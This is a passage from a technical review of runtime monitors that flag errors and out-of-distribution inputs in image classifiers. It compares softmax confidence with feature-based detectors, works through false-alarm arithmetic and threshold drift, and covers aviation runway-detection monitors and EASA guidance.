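Some published comparisons may have understated how well softmax confidence catches errors. Jaeger and colleagues found that computers often round very high confidences to exactly 1, which makes them indistinguishable from one another. For one network on CIFAR-10, the AUC for catching errors was 0.859 with the usual 32-bit numbers and 0.949 with 64-bit numbers. The fix is to use 64-bit numbers or to scale the scores down before applying softmax.

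A second study scored the same detectors on both goals. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, collected 31,807 pictures from 637 classes that ImageNet classifiers don't know, and checked them by hand to remove any that showed a known class. The pictures come from the same larger collection as ImageNet, so they differ from the training images in content but hardly in style. The table shows the average AUC over 13 networks. "Failures" counts every wrong prediction as bad, whether the class is known or novel.

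| Detector | Novel classes | Failures, ordinary and novel images | Failures, corrupted and novel images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.798 | 0.869 | 0.808 |
| Energy | 0.799 | 0.831 | 0.755 |
| ViM | 0.798 | 0.825 | 0.707 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.648 | 0.659 | 0.571 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.593 | 0.550 | 0.519 |

Once the novel images no longer differed in style, the newer detectors lost their advantage on novel classes. Softmax confidence was clearly the best at detecting failures. To find out why, Yang and colleagues compared it with the highest raw score before softmax. The two ranked novel images almost identically, but the classifier's mistakes on ordinary ImageNet pictures appeared more familiar by the raw score. That looks like an improvement in an OOD test, because those pictures are in-distribution, but it leaves the operator with more unflagged errors.

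A detector can also flag an image that the classifier labels correctly. When Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the network still labelled it correctly with 98% confidence. ViM had rated the original as more familiar than 99% of the novel-class images, but it rated the zoomed version as more familiar than only 62% of them, so a strict threshold on ViM would reject the zoomed version.

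The weak figures for the Mahalanobis distance are partly out of date, because they predate its normalised version. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025), a more recent benchmark, nevertheless found that simple scores based on the predicted probabilities were best at catching ordinary misclassifications. In convolutional networks, scores that use the geometry of the features became more competitive as the images moved further from the training data. Probability-based scores therefore suit an operator who expects confusions between known classes, and a feature-based score is a reasonable addition where unfamiliar inputs are likely.

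None of these comparisons included one-class SVMs at every layer, so they don't show whether Deep Validation could beat a well-computed softmax confidence over a realistic mix of errors.

### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, arguing that feature-based and confidence-based OOD detectors do not determine whether an input comes from a different distribution, as they are supposed to, and that better scoring rules cannot fix this. Feature-based detectors measure whether the input's features are far from those of the training images, and confidence-based detectors measure how unsure the network is about which known label to choose.

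Their clearest example is a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, which labels those three classes with 95% accuracy. The network can tell cats from airplanes and trucks without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' features almost completely overlapped the cats'. The Mahalanobis distance separated the two with an AUC of 0.537, barely above chance.

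Li and colleagues identify a second problem, which arises when the features do differ. Only a few directions in the feature space separate familiar images from a given kind of unfamiliar one, and the other directions add noise to the distance. When they used the unfamiliar images themselves to pick the best directions, the AUC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set of unfamiliar images worsened detection of other sets, so a developer who doesn't know which kinds of unfamiliar images will appear can't choose the directions in advance.

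A classifier can also have low confidence on familiar inputs. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label can be correct. Confidence-based scores separated these photographs from images of novel classes with an AUC of only about 0.6.

Li and colleagues then go through the usual remedies:

- Adding a feature-based score to a confidence-based one helped on some datasets and not on others. It can't help where the features overlap.
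- Training the network to be unsure about a collection of outliers improved most tests on novel classes, but it lowered accuracy on images with covariate shift by more than ten percentage points.
- An extra class for "anything else" worked only for things that resembled its training examples. A network whose extra class contained cups and skyscrapers recognised bottles as foreign but not hamsters.
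- Larger models learned more features, but slowly. For the largest one tested, pretrained on images from across the internet, the overlap between ImageNet and the novel classes in ImageNet-OOD still accounted for an error of more than 5%.

Li and colleagues argue that OOD detection depends on the ratio $p(x \mid \text{OOD}) / p(x)$, and that modelling the training distribution $p(x)$, which softmax leaves out, gives little information about that ratio. In their example, familiar inputs are numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD inputs are drawn from the same distribution shifted to a mean of 2. A detector that models the familiar data perfectly flags numbers far from 0 in either direction, and its AUC is about 0.855. A detector with a badly wrong model, centred far to the left, in effect flags the largest numbers, and its AUC is about 0.921.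 The wrong model does better because the OOD inputs happen to lie on the right, and it would fail badly if they lay on the left.

### Is this a fault if the aim is to catch errors?

Part of the objection matters less to an operator. Suppose a stop sign in light fog has the same final features as a clear one. The network labels it correctly, and a detector that uses those features will miss the fog. This is a failure at OOD detection, but it does not harm the driver. In this case, checking whether the network's internal features are typical is closer to what the operator needs than checking where the image came from.

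The same reasoning applies to photographs with several objects. Li and colleagues count flagging them as a mistake because they are in-distribution. An operator might still want the alarm, since a network that scores two labels about equally is more likely to give the wrong one.

The objection still holds when an image has features typical of the wrong class. For example, each dog that the network calls a cat is both unfamiliar and misclassified, but a detector at the last hidden layer can't identify either problem, whichever formula it uses, because the features there don't distinguish the dog from a cat. Checking earlier layers as well, as Deep Validation does, may not help, because a network that was never trained to tell cats from dogs may have discarded the difference early on or never computed it.

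The less fog and tilt affect a network's features, the harder it is for a monitor to detect them from those features. Li and colleagues therefore advise deciding for each kind of shift whether the system should handle it or detect it. For known objects in mild fog, it is usually better for the system to handle the shift. The monitor then only needs to catch the cases the system fails to handle, which is OMS detection.

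### Replies from OOD researchers

Few papers have replied directly to Li and colleagues so far, and none refutes them. *Position* (2026), a paper on representing uncertainty, cites their work in support of a clearer common framework for the different kinds of shift. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, shows that some apparent detector failures are caused by faults in the tests. In a benchmark of scanned documents, a detector had an AUC of 0.326 at flagging memos as a novel class, but the model had trained on memos and the detector had learned from them as normal examples. After retraining without memos, the AUC was 0.911.

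Balachandran calls this complementary to the critique, and the corrected tests support it. A simple classifier trained on labelled examples of both groups separated familiar from novel documents with an AUC between 0.87 and 1.00 on 19 clean tests. No detector fitted only to familiar documents matched that performance. The information needed to separate the groups was present, but the detectors could not identify which part of it mattered without examples of the novel class.

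OOD researchers disagree mostly about covariate shift. According to *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024), some treat all shifted images of known classes as acceptable, others treat them all as OOD, and a third group decides image by image. The most notable proposal of the third kind, by Averly and Chao, bases the decision on the model's own predictions, which makes it much the same as OMS detection.

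*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues that a monitor should accept shifted images, because a model is supposed to generalise beyond its training distribution and flagging every new style of picture works against this. *COOkeD* (2025) also counts shifted images as in-distribution because the classifier "should be able to classify them". But the ResNet-34 should also have been able to classify brightened cats and ships, and it got 62% of the images wrong at a brightness factor of 4. A test that follows this rule would reward a monitor for accepting all of those images, including the ones the classifier got wrong.

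*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) takes the opposite view, that a monitor should flag a shift because it can make predictions unreliable. The medical examples in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) make this view more persuasive. Photographs of skin lesions sometimes contain ink marks left by a doctor, which can lower a classifier's accuracy. The ink isn't recorded in the patient's file, so only a check of the image itself can give a warning.

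Their results also show that this warning can be unreliable. They tested 40 detectors and found that most were better at detecting an unexpected mark if its colour resembled that of the object the classifier had learned to recognise. For a classifier of reddish lesions, the AUC of the Mahalanobis distance was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black. Colour varies widely among normal images, so the Mahalanobis distance gives it little weight and can miss a change of colour. Performance dropped more for feature-based detectors than for confidence-based ones. What matters to an operator is how much the ink harms the diagnosis, and black ink that a detector misses may still do so.

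### The case for flagging novel classes even so

Novel classes still need to be detected. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) defines OOD detection as finding inputs for which no available label can be correct. Under that definition, the classifier mislabels every input that should be flagged, so novelty detection differs from error detection only in leaving mistakes on known classes to other checks.

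Novel classes also need a different fix from errors on known classes. More pictures of trucks in the rain may help a network that confuses two kinds of truck in those conditions, but if it meets an object for which it has no label, somebody has to add a class. Yang and colleagues say this is why novelty detection still matters in practice, since systems that keep learning need to know which pictures to collect.

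OMS tests also have a weakness here, because they usually count every error equally. If a classifier makes 99 harmless confusions between types of van and one mistake about a bear in the road, a monitor that catches only the van errors has a recall of 99%. An operator who cares mostly about rare and dangerous objects should measure recall for them separately, even if softmax confidence performs best across all errors.

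Flagging an unfamiliar image may sometimes make sense even when the classifier gets it right. Pei and colleagues found that a network can be right at one brightness and wrong at a slightly different one, so a correct answer far from the training data may be partly luck. Under OMS detection, an alarm on such an image counts as false, but it may be a useful early warning in a system that sees the same object in many successive frames.

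## Turning a detector's score into a decision in operation

An alarm is useful only if the system can then do something safer than act on the classifier's label. Take the invented example of a stop sign in fog, to which Deep Validation gave a total discrepancy of 0.50. The classifier labels the sign "speed limit", and the monitor raises an alarm because 0.50 exceeds its threshold of 0.1. The car then needs a fallback, which is an action that doesn't rely on that label.

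One fallback is a second source of information, such as a stored map that shows a stop sign at that junction. The two sources must fail under different conditions, so a second camera behind the same fogged windscreen adds little. Another fallback is a person. A clinic can send a doubtful scan to a doctor, who has time to study it, but a driver may have only a second or two. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's system gave no warning or gave it just before impact. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, tells regulators that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that the person needs a workable role, with training, alerts and a way to override the system. A vehicle can also slow down or stop, and a program that only sorts photographs can abstain by returning no label.

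### Setting the threshold

A developer with no corner cases to tune on can still set the false alarm rate. This requires normal images that were not used to train the classifier or the monitor, since both fit their training images more closely than new ones. The developer removes any images that the classifier mislabels, scores the rest, and sets the threshold so that the chosen share of scores exceeds it. For a false alarm rate of 2% on 10,000 scored images, the threshold lies just below the 200th-highest score.

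That 2% is an estimate. If the images are independent, the true rate is probably between 1.7% and 2.3%. With 500 images, it could be from about 0.8% to 3.2%.

The right rejection rate depends on the consequences of a false alarm. In one experiment in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) chose a cautious threshold that rejected 30% of the training images, a rate few operators could accept.

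The false alarm rate also drifts when conditions change. Suppose normal scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold of 2.05 gives 2% false alarms. If winter light raises every score by 0.5, the rate triples to 6%, and if it raises them by 1, the rate reaches about 15%. If scores fall by 0.5 instead, false alarms drop to about 0.5%, but the monitor would probably miss more errors too, and nobody would notice that from the alarms.

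Operators seldom learn the correct labels while a system is running. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, reports that monitoring teams therefore often compare the distribution of recent data with that of older data. One common measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. In the example where winter light raises the scores by 0.5, this gap would be about 0.20.

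Such a measure can reveal a change without showing that accuracy has fallen. A developer who then raises the threshold until the alarm rate is back at 2% may be suppressing correct alarms. It is safer to label a sample of recent images first and check whether the classifier still gets them right.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a classifier mislabels 1% of 100,000 images, and its monitor matches SelfChecker's average rates, catching 60.56% of the errors and wrongly flagging 2.04% of the correct predictions.

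| | Wrong label | Right label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 606 | 2,020 | 2,626 |
| Accepted | 394 | 96,980 | 97,374 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Only about 23% of the alarms are correct. The monitor still lowers the error rate among accepted images from 1% to 0.4%, but it triggers the fallback 2,626 times. A person who spends ten seconds on each flagged image would need a little over seven hours to review them all.

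The monitor raises about 3.3 false alarms for every error it catches, so it is worth using if catching one error prevents more harm than 3.3 false alarms cause. This is easily true if the error is a missed stop sign and a false alarm only slows the car a little, but much less clear if every alarm triggers emergency braking in fast traffic.

As a classifier improves and its errors become rarer, a larger share of the monitor's alarms are false. At an error rate of 0.1%, only about 3% of this monitor's alarms would be correct. People who receive mostly false alarms tend to ignore them, a problem known as alert fatigue. Preventing it was a stated goal of only one of the 136 studies that Naveed and colleagues reviewed.

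### When the images are frames of a video

A camera usually records a sign many times as the car approaches. Suppose the sign appears in ten frames and the classifier is either right in all ten or wrong in all ten. The table shows how often the monitor would raise an alarm under three rules, first if its results are independent across frames and then if they are always identical.

| Rule for an alarm | Errors caught, independent | False alarms, independent | Errors caught, identical | False alarms, identical |
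|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only frame checked | 60.56% | 2.04% | 60.56% | 2.04% |
| At least 1 frame in 10 | 99.99% | 18.6% | 60.56% | 2.04% |
| At least 3 frames in 10 | 98.9% | 0.09% | 60.56% | 2.04% |

The three-frame rule makes a mediocre monitor excellent if the results from the three frames are independent, but the extra frames add nothing if the results are identical. In real video the results are partly correlated, because fog or glare affects every frame in much the same way.

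Even partial correlation can remove most of the benefit. Suppose that 30% of misclassified signs have features that look normal from every distance, so the monitor misses them in all ten frames. For the single-frame recall to stay at 60.56%, the monitor must catch the other signs in about 87% of frames. Over ten frames it will catch nearly all of those, but its total recall can't exceed 70%, however many frames it checks. Collecting ten frames at 30 per second also takes a third of a second, in which a car at 60 mph travels about 9 metres.

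Correlation between frames also makes the monitor's measured rates less certain. If 1,000 wrong frames show only 100 different signs, a measured recall of 61% could easily be off by ten percentage points, compared with about three for 1,000 unrelated images. The same applies to a threshold set on held-out video, where 10,000 frames from a few drives may provide no more information than a few hundred separate photographs.

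### Measuring the whole system

Recall and the false alarm rate treat every error as equally harmful and ignore what happens after an alarm. Guerin and colleagues propose three measures that include the consequences. Let $S(x)$ be the total safety reward that follows from the system's response to input $x$, and $M(x)$ the total progress it then makes with its task. The subscript $f$ stands for the model alone, $(f,m)$ for the model with its monitor, and $f^*$ for a model that is always right. Averaging over the conditions of use gives

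$$\text{SG} = \mathbb{E}\left[S_{(f,m)} - S_f\right], \qquad \text{RH} = \mathbb{E}\left[S_{f^*} - S_{(f,m)}\right], \qquad \text{AC} = \mathbb{E}\left[M_f - M_{(f,m)}\right]$$

SG is the safety gain, RH is the residual hazard, and AC is the availability cost. SG and RH add up to the hazard of the model without a monitor.

In the simplest version, every accepted error counts as a loss of one unit of safety, and every false alarm as a loss of one unit of availability. For the 100,000 images above, SG is then 0.00606, RH is 0.00394 and AC is 0.0202. A developer can also weight errors by how serious they are. For example, mistaking a speed limit of 30 for a limit of 20 is less serious than mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit of 30.

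Guerin and colleagues use a simulated car to show how much the scoring matters. A pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and the car should brake when its detector finds a person in the danger zone. The monitor stops the car if the image's contrast falls too low or if detections in successive frames are inconsistent. They ran 53 simulations of up to 220 frames with disturbances such as smoke, sun flare and dropped pixels.

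When scored frame by frame on the detector's mistakes, the monitor removed about three quarters of the hazard and reduced availability by only 6.5%. Over whole drives, it prevented roughly four of eight accidents but cut driving time by 80%, because a single alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. Even a low false alarm rate per frame therefore ended most journeys early. A car that could check again and drive on would lose less time. The simulated car also stopped instantly, so the monitor prevented more accidents than it would with real brakes.

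Stopping is not always safe either. In another experiment, a drone that had lost its position had to find somewhere to land. Its model labelled a low-resolution aerial picture and proposed landing zones. The monitor then rechecked each zone at full resolution and rejected any that contained a road or building. If it rejected every zone, the drone cut its motors and opened a parachute where it was.

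The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when measured by the unsafe zones it rejected, but only about a third when measured by where the drone finally came down. Rejecting a good zone could leave the drone with only its parachute, possibly over a road, so a false alarm here is a safety problem as well as an inconvenience, and the monitor can even make the drone less safe than having no monitor.

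### Three monitors for an aircraft landing

In April 2026, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, applied these measures to a system that finds the runway in pictures taken during an approach. They connected three monitors in series:

1. The conditions monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angles, measured by other sensors, lie within the operational design domain, the conditions for which engineers designed the system.
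2. The image monitor compares the picture's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges with their ranges in the training images.
3. The feature monitor checks the detector's internal features against boxes fitted only to correct detections, much like Outside-the-Box.

The first two don't need the detector's output, so they can reject a picture before the detector runs. Dario and colleagues use the term "OOD monitor" only for methods that use the input alone, and call any method that uses the model's features or output an "OMS monitor". By that definition, Deep Validation and most published OOD detectors are OMS monitors.

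The runway detector was trained on 6,410 synthetic pictures of 22 runways and tested on 2,212 pictures of 79 other runways. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway, located it too imprecisely or reported one that wasn't there. This happened on 20.2% of the images. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published scores.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images rejected | Errors caught |
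|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 21% | 23% |
| Image | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19% | 20% |
| Features | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 11% | 20% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 41% | 48% |

Dario and colleagues point out that the combined safety gain is close to the sum of the separate gains, and conclude that the monitors complement one another. The last two columns are less encouraging, because the three monitors together rejected 41% of the images and caught 48% of the errors, while rejecting 41% at random would catch 41% of the errors on average. The conditions and image monitors were barely better than chance, so only the feature monitor gave much information about which images the detector got wrong. The detector was still wrong on about 18% of the images that all three monitors accepted.

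This comparison slightly undervalues the conditions monitor, which is meant to enforce the limits within which the developer vouches for the system. A pilot would not want it to accept an approach outside those limits just because the detector found the runway.

The study also gives a real example of a drifting threshold. The image monitor's thresholds cut off the most extreme 1% of values for each of four properties. Even if that meant 1% at both ends, they should have rejected at most 8% of the training images. On the new runways, the monitor rejected about 18% of the images that had already passed the conditions check. The new airports may have looked different, or the curves fitted to the properties may have been a poor match.

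In a second test, Dario and colleagues added five corruptions at three strengths. Under the lightest Gaussian noise, the image monitor rejected 99.8% of images, although the detector was right on 68% of them. They consider this acceptable because such corruption is rare in practice. Under the heaviest noise, the feature monitor flagged 46% of the images the detector got right and only 6% of those it got wrong. A likely reason is that the monitor examines the features of each runway the detector reports, so it has nothing to examine when the detector misses the runway.

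Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reduce availability too much for safety-critical use. Their pictures came from Google Earth, so the results don't show how the monitors would handle images from a real aircraft camera.

### What regulators ask for

Aviation has the most detailed official guidance. In a concept paper from March 2024, EASA lists what an applicant should build into a system that uses machine learning:

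- an indication of confidence in the output, based on measurements or on an estimate of uncertainty
- a check that inputs stay within the operational design domain, in both range and distribution
- checks that outputs and their confidence stay within specified limits
- a record of the monitoring results, with enough data to reconstruct the system's behaviour after an incident

EASA also expects the applicant to check data from daily operation for deviations, such as inputs drifting away from the original assumptions. These objectives do not prescribe a particular detector or an acceptable false alarm rate. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) argues that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about the whole system into requirements for the machine-learning component.

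Sources differ on how binding the certification guidance is. Torens and Gupta (2025), in *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, summarise it as "mandatory supervision" of operating conditions. The concept paper itself is milder: it says what applicants "should" do and describes itself as not yet definitive or detailed guidance.

EASA is preparing firmer rules. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. The third version of the concept paper, released for comment in June 2026 (EASA, 2026), extends to operations where the human user may be absent. In those operations, handing control to a person on board would no longer be an option.

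EASA's guidance distinguishes a system's input, its output and its internal picture of the situation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) argues that only the first two have established monitors. It proposes discarding a prediction if the network's features lack the content that its final layer has been shown to rely on, even if the image looks ordinary and the output is confident.

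*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) summarises a 2019 report by eleven automotive companies. The report's principles for road vehicles include a defined operational design domain, a handover that either the driver or the vehicle can start, and data recording. These principles come from the industry and are not law, but a regulator may still examine a monitor after crashes, as NHTSA did with Tesla's.

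Actual practice is harder to judge because only 13% of the studies in the review by Naveed and colleagues included an evaluation in industry. Just over half tested their ideas only in laboratory or academic settings, and about a quarter offered no real evaluation. Several studies list having to set thresholds by hand as a drawback. The review left out papers that only propose a new detector, so its findings apply more to the systems built around detectors than to methods like Deep Validation.

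### Labelling flagged images and retraining

Flagged images can be used as new training data. An annotator labels each one, preferably with the frames before and after it and any readings from other sensors. Images that nobody can identify go into the monitor's test set instead, and novel objects may need a new class.

The flagged images are a biased sample, however. In the example with 100,000 images, they include 606 errors but none of the 394 that the monitor missed, which may be of a different kind. A developer can look for missed errors by also labelling a random sample of accepted images, but this is slow. With an error rate of 0.4%, a sample of 1,000 contains about four errors, so finding 25 would take more than 6,000 images.

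The closest evidence on whether retraining helps comes from generated failures, not images flagged in use. In Vekariya and colleagues' fuzzing experiments, retraining helped greatly with similar failures, but it badly lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-100 images when the failures were mostly variations of a few images. Flagged video carries the same risk because hundreds of frames may show one sign in one patch of fog, so it makes sense to keep a few frames per event and mix them with ordinary training images.

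The test data need similar care. Dario and colleagues put all the pictures of a given runway in either the training set or the validation set, because pictures of one runway are so alike. A developer who retrains on some frames of a foggy drive and tests on the others will overestimate the improvement, because those frames are also alike.

Retraining a classifier changes its internal features, so the developer has to refit any monitor that uses them and set a new threshold. The monitor's normal examples should include only images that the retrained classifier labels correctly, or the monitor will learn to accept conditions, such as fog, in which the classifier still fails.
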